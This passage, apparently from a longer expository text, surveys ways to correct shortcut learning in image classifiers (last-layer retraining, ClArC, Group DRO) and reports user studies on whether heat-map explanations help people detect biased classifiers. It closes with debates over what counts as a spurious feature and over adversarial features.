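Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a correction that takes less computation. They train a network normally, then keep all its layers except the last, which they replace with a new one trained on a smaller set with the same number of pictures in every group. In the invented network that calculates a wolf score of 2a + 3s from an animal unit and a snow unit, this would leave both units unchanged and reduce the snow unit's weight below 3.

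They compared the results on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The task for the faces was to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group was blond men, at 1% of the pictures. The averages here weight the groups by their shares of the training data:

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
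| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Both corrections lower the average by a few points and raise the worst group by far more.

Retraining the last layer can work only if the earlier layers already represent the bird. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Another network, trained on pictures in which every bird had its typical background, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test pictures and 94% on grey ones. The networks trained with the shortcut had learned to recognise the birds about as well as if there had been none, but gave the background too much weight.

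All of these networks had first trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned about birds before they saw Waterbirds. To rule this out, the researchers also trained networks from scratch on collages of two small pictures, much like those of Shah and colleagues. When the easy half always matched the label, the networks relied on it entirely, but a new last layer could still identify what the other half showed if it was a digit or a piece of clothing. With cars and trucks, it could do so reliably only if the easy half sometimes didn't match the label in training. Shah's finding that networks can fail to learn a harder feature therefore holds for the most extreme case, but many networks that seem to ignore a feature have learned it.

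The method also has limits on more varied pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on the kind of repainted pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of answers that followed shape rose only from 21.4% to 34.0%, far less than when Geirhos and colleagues trained a whole network on such pictures. Retraining can also improve the balance of weights while still leaving some weight on the background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves networks susceptible to spurious correlations.

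### Removing a shortcut found in heat maps

The methods so far assume that the developer knows the shortcut. In *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019) looked for unknown shortcuts by clustering heat maps. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to inspect by hand, so they ranked the classes by how clearly their heat maps separated into clusters. "Laptop" came first because its pictures included a set of computer-drawn laptops in identical poses. A high rank is a reason to inspect a class but doesn't prove there is a shortcut, since a distinct cluster may also reflect a sound way of recognising some of the pictures.

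Anders and another group of colleagues later published a way to remove what such a search finds, called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set out its steps. The developer takes pictures of one class, some with the shortcut and some without, and finds the direction in a layer's activations that separates them, as TCAV does for a concept. Using a single class helps to keep differences between the classes out of this direction. A new step in the network then gives every picture the same value along it:

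h(x) = x − (v · x)v + (v · z)v

x is the list of activations for a picture, v is the shortcut's direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average of x over pictures without the shortcut. In the network with a wolf score of 2a + 3s, suppose a wolf on grass has a = 3 and s = 0.4, and a husky on snow has a = 0.5 and s = 5. The husky's wolf score is 16 and the wolf's is 7.2. If pictures without snow have an average s of 0.4, the new step sets s to 0.4 for both animals. The husky's score falls to 2.2 and the wolf's stays at 7.2.

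This version, projective ClArC, may need no further training. Another version adds the shortcut to every picture and then retrains the later layers, which can no longer use it to tell pictures apart. Both depend on finding the right direction. If the measured "snow" direction also contains some information about the animal, the new step removes that too, even from pictures that never contained snow.

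A later variant, right-reason ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the shortcut's direction, without editing the activations. It applies Ross and colleagues' idea to a concept instead of a set of pixels, so it can handle a colour cast that covers the whole picture.

### Which corrections hold up with little data?

Delzer and Bender compared five methods in April 2026. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters each picture until the network changes its answer and then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If a husky is still a husky after the program has added snow, the altered picture joins the training set with the label "husky". Each method requires different knowledge from the developer, as does the penalty of Ross and colleagues, which the study did not test:

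| Method | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Penalty on marked pixels | The irrelevant region, marked in some of the pictures |
| Group DRO | A record of the misleading cue for every training picture |
| Last-layer retraining | The same record for a smaller set with enough pictures in every group |
| ClArC (both tested versions) | Pictures of one class with and without the cue |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | A teacher who can label altered pictures correctly |

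The study used nine training sets. Eight had only 1,000 pictures each, divided between training and validation, the set used to choose among versions of a network. Each group that broke the correlation had eight pictures in training and two in validation. The ninth set, of egg follicles from ovaries, was larger and had a natural correlation between a follicle's stage of growth and its size. These are the worst-group accuracies for five of the nine sets, when the methods that need a record of the cue had a correct one:

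| Task (misleading cue) | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right-reason ClArC | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 63.0% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling (strength of a watermark) | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 14.3% | 65.4% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
| Cancer in tissue (colour from the hospital) | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
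| Stage of a follicle (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The counterfactual method had the highest accuracy averaged over the four groups in six of the nine sets. On the tissue pictures in the table, it left that average unchanged but lowered accuracy on the worst group, and the researchers could not find out why. Only Group DRO and projective ClArC improved the average in all nine sets, sometimes by less than a point. With only about 150 test pictures, the follicle results are too close to rank.

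Some features of the study favoured the counterfactual method. Bender was the lead author of the paper that introduced it, and Delzer has co-written a paper on it. The study replaced the human teacher with a network trained on balanced data, which a developer with a biased collection wouldn't have. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training pictures, usually eight per group, although its inventors recommend new ones. The networks had mostly memorised those pictures, which left few errors to learn from. Last-layer retraining did much better on the follicle set, where it had 93 pictures per group. Its poor results in this study are therefore compatible with its good ones on Waterbirds.

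Delzer and Bender also repeated the tests with groups found by clustering heat maps instead of a correct record of the cue. They could not obtain usable groups for four of the nine sets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they mostly drew the boundaries by hand, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could do so. In one set of faces, only 20% of the pictures that the clustering assigned to a rare group belonged there. Such errors reduced the accuracy of Right-reason ClArC most. On that set, its worst-group accuracy was 32.6% with correct groups and 12.6% with the clustered ones.

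It was also hard to choose among the corrected networks. When a group has only two validation pictures, a network's measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the network may get both right by luck. The ClArC methods have many settings to try, which makes it more likely that at least one network will do well by luck. A developer with so few exceptions may be unable to tell whether a correction has worked, even if she knows exactly what the shortcut is.

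### Correcting the heat map without correcting the network

A network can satisfy a penalty on gradients and still depend on the pixels marked as irrelevant. In the earlier example of a metal marker on an X-ray, one network's disease score stopped rising once the marker reached half brightness. When the marker is fully bright, the gradient is zero, so the penalty of Ross and colleagues is also zero, even though removing the marker would lower the score by 0.6. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can vanish when a network is confident.

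In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether better heat maps go with better performance. They made pictures containing one or two crosses and trained a network to count them. A mark in a bottom corner indicated the correct count in the training pictures and the wrong count in the test pictures. An ordinary network learned to rely on the mark and had an AUC of 0 on the test pictures, meaning it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross pictures in the wrong order.

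The researchers trained another network on pictures in which they had scrambled everything except the crosses, so it could not learn the shortcut. It did well on the new pictures, but its heat maps still highlighted the mark. Networks trained with two methods that penalised gradients outside the crosses also avoided the shortcut, and their heat maps moved away from the mark. However, their training was unstable and they never reached the best performance, so a developer who judged the networks by their heat maps would have rejected the better one.

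For the toy pictures as a whole, networks with better maps still tended to perform better. On medical images, Viviano and colleagues found no strong correspondence between map quality and performance. The corrections improved performance when test data differed from training data, but not because the maps had moved towards the regions experts marked. Some causes of failure may have no location in the picture. Heat maps that match an expert's marks are therefore weak evidence that a correction has worked, especially if training rewarded the match.

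### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Suppose a fence is a third independent cue in the photographs of cows and camels, and it indicates the right class 93% of the time. Its log-odds are 2.59, between those of the background (2.94) and the animal's shape (2.44). Any two cues that agree outweigh the third, so the most accurate rule is to follow the majority.

Now the developer balances the backgrounds, which makes that cue worthless. Only the fence and the shape remain, and the fence has the larger weight, so it decides every conflict:

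| Pictures in which | Accuracy before balancing | Accuracy after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| The background is misleading | 86% | 93% |
| The fence is misleading | 87% | 0% |

The classifier does better on the developer's test pictures, which have misleading backgrounds. But it now relies on the fence alone, whereas before, the background and the shape together could outweigh the fence.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found this effect in trained networks. The images showed city and country cars with two misleading cues, the background and a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Methods that reduced reliance on one cue tended to increase reliance on the other. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, cites the result and notes that the problem is harder when nobody knows what the shortcuts are.

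Delzer and Bender found such a case by accident when they clustered heat maps for the hair-colour task. The clusters often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender, which suggests that background colour had also become linked to the label. They corrected the networks only for gender. They had no record of the backgrounds, so they could not check whether the corrected networks relied on background colour more than before.

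## Do explanations lead people to trust the right classifiers?

Developers who can't be sure they have removed every shortcut may leave the last check to the user. For example, a doctor sees the classifier's diagnosis with a heat map and, in theory, rejects the diagnosis if the map highlights something irrelevant. In controlled experiments, however, people have often followed a classifier even when the explanation exposed its flaw.

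### Three things that studies measure

In some studies, researchers ask people whether they trust a system. In others, they record whether people follow its advice, for example by collecting their answers before and after showing it to them. In a third kind, they check whether people rely on the system more when it is right than when it is wrong.

Suppose a doctor at first disagrees with a classifier about 20 patients, and the classifier is right about 12 of them. If she changes her mind about 10 of those 12 and none of the other 8, she follows the classifier only when it is right. If she changes her mind about 6 of the 12 and 4 of the 8, she follows it just as often, but she accepts half of the good advice and half of the bad.

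*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses measures of this third kind. Its 46 participants worked with two disease-screening tools, one trained on balanced data and one on unbalanced data. The choice of tool had more effect on how often people accepted correct advice than on how often they resisted incorrect advice. Some participants relied on a tool too little after noticing systematic errors, so a flawed tool can lead people to ignore its good advice.

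Questionnaires alone can't reveal such differences. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts rated counterfactual images higher than LIME or LRP maps for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those ratings don't show whether they would have recognized a bad classifier.

### Changing the system and measuring trust again

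Jacovi and colleagues turn their definition of warranted trust into a test. Researchers measure people's trust, change how trustworthy the system actually is, and measure trust again. They might damage the model, improve it, or replace it with one that is always right. The more trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, ran an experiment much like this test, but with text instead of images and with different groups of people for each condition. Of their 327 participants, 286 gave valid answers. Each person labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing the answers of one of three classifiers, which were right about 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets. Some participants also saw four highlighted words per tweet, which were either the words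 that most influenced the classifier or words chosen at random. To check the highlights, the researchers gave the best classifier only the highlighted words. Its answer matched its original one for 98% of tweets with the faithful highlights and 74% with the random ones.

| Classifier's accuracy | Explanation | Reported trust | Correct answers changed to the classifier's wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
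| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |

People reported more trust in more accurate classifiers, but explanations did not make their trust more sensitive to accuracy. From the best classifier to the worst, trust fell by 1.0 without explanations, 0.8 with faithful ones and 0.7 with random ones. Random highlights lowered trust in the classifier that was 76% accurate, so people could sometimes tell that an explanation made no sense. The study did not test explanations that look sensible but misdescribe the classifier.

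With the best classifier, people's behaviour contradicted their trust ratings. Those who saw faithful explanations reported less trust than those who saw none, yet they were six times as likely to give up a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one. Following a system when it is wrong is called overreliance. The difference was statistically significant, but it depends on roughly 11 changed answers against 2, because each group had about 32 people and each participant had about one chance to make that mistake with this classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues call their measure of behaviour ambiguous, and the pattern did not appear with the other two classifiers.

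The participants could also see the classifier's mistakes by reading the tweets, which users of a classifier with a hidden shortcut often cannot do.

People do not always adjust their trust to a system's quality, even when that quality varies a great deal. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 643 workers to multiple-choice questions. The workers had help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, but no heat maps, and they behaved almost the same with both language models. The researchers treated each decision as a weighted sum of the worker's evidence and the language model's, both in log-odds, and estimated that workers gave the language model's evidence 0.285 of its proper weight. For example, if a worker's own evidence for an answer is +1 and the language model's independent evidence is −2, the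 correct total is −1, but the worker reaches 1 − 0.285 × 2 = 0.43 and keeps her answer. Better-adjusted trust would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o and hardly at all with Llama-3.1-8b.

### Clinicians with a biased model

In medicine, users often can't see at once that an answer is wrong, and regulators have called for explanations as a safeguard. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested that safeguard with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

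Researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with a model's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each clinician diagnosed two patients without help and six with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated patients aged 80 or older as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

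In this table, the accuracy with each model is the baseline plus the reported change:

| Help from a model | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard, no heat map | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard, heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased, no heat map | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased, heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

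The heat maps did not protect clinicians from the biased model. They recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, which was not statistically significant, though the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Even with the heat maps, clinicians who saw the biased model were clearly less accurate than with no model at all.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team deliberately made the explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice the fault. Without explanations, the biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy mainly by lowering their specificity, so they more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. The study was a web survey of a fairly young group (median age 34), and other kinds of clinician might understand heat maps better.

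*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The last gain was not significant. The experiment did not include a deliberately biased model, so it tested only whether adding the map to the prediction improved accuracy.

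### Do people object to an irrelevant background?

The biased model gave wrong answers as well as odd heat maps. To separate the two, Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, varied the evidence that a simulated classifier appeared to use independently of its answers. Fifty-nine people looked at pictures of trespassers near railway tracks, each labelled "dangerous" or "not dangerous". As an explanation, they saw five other pictures that supposedly activated the classifier in the same way. If all five shared a feature with the original, such as the person's distance from the tracks, the classifier was apparently using it. If only two or three did, it was apparently ignoring it. Participants rated the classifier's performance from 0 to 100:

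| Feature | Rating when the same in all five | Rating when varied | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 0.465 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 | 0.405 |
| Person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 0.466 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 0.046 (not significant) |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings associated with a feature after setting aside the effects of the other features. People cared about the three relevant features, but they should also have rated the classifier lower when the background stayed the same across the explanation pictures, since that suggested the classifier was using it. Only five of the 59 people rated it lower by 5 points or more, while 14 rated it higher by 5 points or more and the ratings of the other 40 differed by less than 5 points. When the pictures varied in distance, people on average rated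 the classifier higher if the background stayed the same.

An instruction video had warned participants that pictures too similar to the original raise doubts about whether a classifier will work on new ones. But all the pictures came from one railway testing site, and their backgrounds differed only superficially. Some participants may have noticed the repetition and thought it harmless.

### Why a heat map can mislead

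A heat map shows only where the influential pixels are, so the viewer has to guess what the network detected there. Suppose a map for a collapsed lung highlights one side of the chest. A doctor who knows that the edge of the lung is visible there may assume that the network detected the edge, when it actually responded to a drain in the same area. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls this the "illusion of interpretability" and warns that it is a particular risk when the map agrees with clinical intuition.

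Heat maps also influence which kinds of features people consider. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) asked participants which features a classifier was sensitive to. When participants had heat maps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones a map could highlight, such as fur patterns, rather than general attributes of the picture. This share was significantly larger than without maps (η² = 0.295). A user who thinks mainly about specific parts of the picture may overlook a shortcut based on overall colour or blur.

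An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles and were shown an AI's answer, then explanations. Their accuracy rose after they saw the answer and levelled off once the explanations appeared, but their confidence rose only with the explanations. The sample is small, but participants had a reason to take care because they earned more for correct answers.

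People may also hardly read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who used tables of data to predict which students would drop out of university. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In one task, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the incorrect option, and 87% of those who saw the explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

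The participants were not simply careless. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, and quick final decisions were no less accurate than slow ones. In the task with the hidden instruction, the AI had also agreed with every participant's first choice. Across all tasks, people took only a little over half as long to decide when the AI agreed with them. When a classifier is right for the wrong reason, a competent user agrees with its answer and so has little reason to study the explanation, which is a problem for anyone who expects users to discover shortcuts.

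### When people do notice the flaw

Müller and Klausing point out that earlier studies in which people detected a bias mostly used easily isolated features, such as a watermark. The viewer sees one small patch and easily concludes that it should not matter. In the railway experiment, people had to notice a background repeated across several complicated pictures and then decide that the repetition was a fault.

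A warning seems to help more when it names the suspicious feature. The general warning in the railway experiment had little effect. In the Adebayo study of dog breed classifiers, only one group tended to reject the faulty classifier, and that group knew which signals to look for and used TCAV.

Examples can also help, especially if people have to use them to predict what the classifier will do. The students who saw the wolf classifier had two photographs in which the animal and the background conflicted. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) used a similarly biased classifier with 242 people. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that reports the same experiments, participants studied five examples and then predicted the classifier's answers to seven new pictures. Anyone who relied only on knowledge of wolves and huskies would predict badly, so participants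 had to find the classifier's rule to do well. Müller and Klausing count this among the studies in which explanations helped people find a bias. But people who saw maps that contained no information about the classifier predicted its answers worse than people who saw no maps.

Evidence is mixed on whether domain knowledge protects people from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not, and all four gave domain experts tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that participants in many of the other studies had little incentive to check the advice. But Jabbour's clinicians were also working on a familiar kind of task, and the biased model still misled them.

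*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a more favourable result from Julian Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with a model and heat maps than with the model alone. A lesion has a definite location, so a radiologist can check the area the map highlights. This helps radiologists catch wrong answers but doesn't show how the network reached them, and the paper acknowledges that such explanations may not reliably reveal spurious correlations.

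Another approach is to make users commit to an answer before they see the classifier's. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which this and similar designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although participants liked them less. This approach does not fully prevent overreliance, since Papenmeier's participants had also labelled every tweet before they saw the classifier's answers.

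## What makes evidence relevant, and who decides?

A heat map can show a user that the wolf classifier relies on snow, but if she rejects the classifier for that reason, she is using her own judgement that snow is irrelevant. Hardly anyone would dispute that judgement, but the audit of skin-cancer classifiers found features, such as brown spots on the surrounding skin, whose relevance is unclear even to dermatologists. Researchers also use "spurious" in different senses, and a feature can be spurious in one sense but not in another.

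### Four meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or from a common cause, without either thing affecting the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night sky. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious, yet someone could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness.

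To find out what machine learning researchers mean by the word, Bell and Wang analysed 65 papers, 49 from a random sample of search results and 16 that other papers often cited. They found that researchers seldom ask whether a correlation is causal. Instead, they object to it because it is irrelevant to the task, because it doesn't hold for new data, because a person would not use it, or because it does harm. These objections can lead to different conclusions about the same feature:

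| Objection | Snow behind a wolf | Water behind a gull | Drain beside a collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the task | Yes, if the task is to name the animal | Yes for recognising the bird itself, no for guessing the likeliest species at a site | Yes for finding new cases, no for finding treated ones in an archive |
| Fails on new data | Yes, in summer or in a zoo | Seldom on the coast, often at an inland rubbish tip | Seldom at other hospitals, often before treatment |
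| A person would not use it | Mostly true | False, since birdwatchers use habitat | True of a radiologist looking for a new case |
| Does harm | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if doctors miss an untreated patient |

Each objection also depends on a choice that researchers often leave unstated. Bell and Wang describe an ImageNet picture of a man holding up a tench, a kind of fish. Only the fish seems relevant, because ImageNet has a label for "tench" and none for "angler". Every correlation fails in some imaginable dataset, so a developer who wants a classifier to generalise has to say which data it should generalise to. Comparing a classifier with people assumes that people see alike, although psychologists have found differences in visual perception between societies.

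Even a stable correlation can cause harm. Online abuse often mentions minority groups, so a program that detects abuse can use such mentions as a clue, but it will then flag harmless posts about those groups.

### Changing the feature and keeping the object

A causal definition seems to avoid these choices. It counts a feature as spurious if changing it without changing the object should not change the label. A wolf on grass is still a wolf, a gull in a car park is still a gull, and a collapsed lung is still collapsed if someone erases the drain from the X-ray. The two backgrounds and the drain are all spurious by this definition.

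Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this idea into a condition on the classifier:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Here z is the feature that should not matter, such as the background. X(z) is the picture we would have seen with that background and everything else the same, and f is the classifier's answer. Swapping backgrounds tests this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues also prove that the most accurate classifier among those that meet the condition in the training data is still the most accurate of them when the spurious link changes. They assume, among other things, that the causal relations and the overall share of each label stay the same.

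Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide which feature should not matter. They note that using a film's genre to predict its rating may or may not be reasonable, depending on the application.

It also requires altered pictures, which are often unavailable. Without them, a developer can check only for statistical patterns that a classifier meeting the condition would produce, and which patterns those are depends on how the data arose. Suppose 80 of 100 photographed wolves and 20 of 100 photographed huskies are on snow. If the species determines how the animal looks in the picture, a classifier that ignores snow should answer "wolf" equally often for wolves with and without snow. The same should hold for huskies, and a perfect classifier passes this check.

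Now suppose the developer wrongly believes that the picture determines the label, and that some common cause links the label to snow. The check that follows from this belief is whether the classifier outputs "wolf" equally often with and without snow, regardless of which animals are in the pictures. The perfect classifier fails this check because it outputs "wolf" for 80 of the 100 pictures with snow and 20 of the 100 without. A classifier that passes could label at most 140 of the 200 pictures correctly.

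Researchers disagree about which account fits image classification. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) ends with an invented conversation between two students. One reports the view that a handwritten digit is an effect of the number the writer had in mind, so the label comes before the picture. The other replies that the labels in most collections are annotations, which people produce by looking at the picture, so the picture comes before the label. An X-ray labelled with a biopsy result is a different case, because nobody derived the label from the image.

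If the label comes from a radiologist's report, the radiologist may have written "collapsed lung" because they saw a drain in the image. Erasing the drain before the radiologist saw the image would not have changed the lung, but it might have changed the label. Someone therefore has to decide whether the classifier should predict the state of the lung or the contents of the report.

Even with the right account of the data, the statistical check can miss a classifier that responds to the background. Suppose a classifier recognises only large wolves on grass and only small wolves on snow, and half the wolves in each setting are large. It recognises half the wolves in each setting, so the rates match, but changing the background would change its answer for every wolf. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves more generally that passing such a check does not limit how far a classifier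 can depart from the causal condition.

### Habitat as evidence

A feature can be spurious by the causal definition and still carry information. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) uses the example of restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to appear with praise and sushi with complaints. Replacing "sushi" with "pizza" would not change the reviewer's opinion, but the dish still helps predict that opinion.

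A bird's habitat is evidence of its species. Gulls live near water because of how they feed and breed, so that link will remain even if the photographer changes. If 95% of the gulls in the images a classifier is used on are near water, and 95% of the other birds are not, ignoring the water discards good evidence.

Biologists' software already uses this kind of evidence. *Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping* (2023) describes models that learned where species live from 35.5 million sightings on iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. The researchers combined these models with an image classifier that had no geographical information, and tested the result on 282,974 photographs of 39,444 species. Compared with the classifier alone, the best model raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points and the worst lowered it by 5.6.

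A simple way to combine an image classifier's prediction with the photo's location is to multiply the probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives one species of gull a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, but their chances of occurring at that place are 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.36, so the second species now has a probability of about 92% (0.36 divided by the total, 0.39).

These experiments used map coordinates. Unlike with the background of a photograph, a user can see how much the location changed the answer and can switch it off. If a network has learned to use water during training, its score mixes the water with the bird, and it gives the water a weight that suited the training pictures but may be wrong elsewhere. *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2019) also models which photographers record which species. This may help to predict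 a label, but few people would call it evidence about the animal.

Whether habitat should count also depends on what the user wants to know. It helps someone who wants to name a bird on a beach. But if an ecologist wants to know whether gulls are moving inland, a classifier that treats nearby water as evidence of a gull will miss the birds she is looking for. *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026) describes a plant identifier that lowers the score of any species with few or no recorded sightings within 250 kilometres. This rule suits a survey of established plants, but it could hide a species that has just arrived.

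For some labels, the surroundings are most of the evidence. *Automated detection of wild and cultivated plants in citizen science records* (2026) uses the background of a photograph, such as a natural or human-made setting, to help decide whether a plant is wild. A rose in a garden and the same rose on a hillside should get different labels, so training a network to ignore the background would be a mistake here.

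### Patterns that people cannot see

People can discuss whether water is relevant because they can see it, but networks also use patterns that people can't see. One sign of this is the adversarial example, a picture that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network answer wrongly. Many researchers have regarded these errors as accidents of training.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them come from real patterns in the data. They consider a task with two classes, written as y = +1 and y = −1, and call a feature f useful if it goes with the right class on average:

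average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

The feature is robust if it remains useful after an opponent has made the worst small change δ to each picture:

average of [smallest value of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

An animal's ears are robust in this sense, because no invisible change can remove them. A faint pattern spread over many pixels may be useful but not robust.

To show that such patterns exist, the researchers took a picture of, say, a dog and altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". To a person, the result looks like a mislabelled dog. They built a training set entirely from such pictures, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on ordinary pictures with correct labels. In one version, they chose each new label at random. In another, they gave every picture of one class the same wrong label, such as "cat"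 for every dog.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row has the lowest figures but is the most striking, because a network that had learned from the visible shapes in that training set would get every test image wrong, labeling every dog as a cat, for example. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned invisible patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

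Ilyas and colleagues conclude that tails and ears are no more natural to a classifier than other features that predict the label equally well. Not every adversarial example exploits such features. They acknowledge that other researchers have constructed some from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning faults in one network's weights rather than patterns in the data.

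The experiment also doesn't show where the patterns come from. The test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, so a trace left by cameras or file compression would pass the test as easily as fine detail in a cat's fur. Stojnić and colleagues showed that networks can learn such traces.

### Discovery or artefact?

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, replies that a pattern that isn't noise may still be an artefact, produced by the method of observation, rather than a real feature of the object. A lens flare in a photograph helps to predict where the light was, but the flare was not in the scene. But many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that most people can't. A person who dismissed those contrasts as artefacts would misunderstand the birds' courtship.

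Buckner connects the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't tell from the observations alone whether to expect green or blue emeralds later. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has given people a sense of similarity that favours "green", because it helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives people a reason to rely on their own categories but does not show that other categories would fail. A network may have found different categories that predict just as well.

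Buckner proposes three ways of investigating an unfamiliar pattern. Researchers can work out which design choices produce which kinds of pattern, as they did with the checkerboard marks that some image generators leave. They can look for the same pattern with very different methods, although networks trained on the same pictures may all pick up the same trace left by the camera. They can also test whether changing the pattern lets them control the thing they are studying. If it does, the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact, though Buckner accepts that this last test may be too strict for some sciences.

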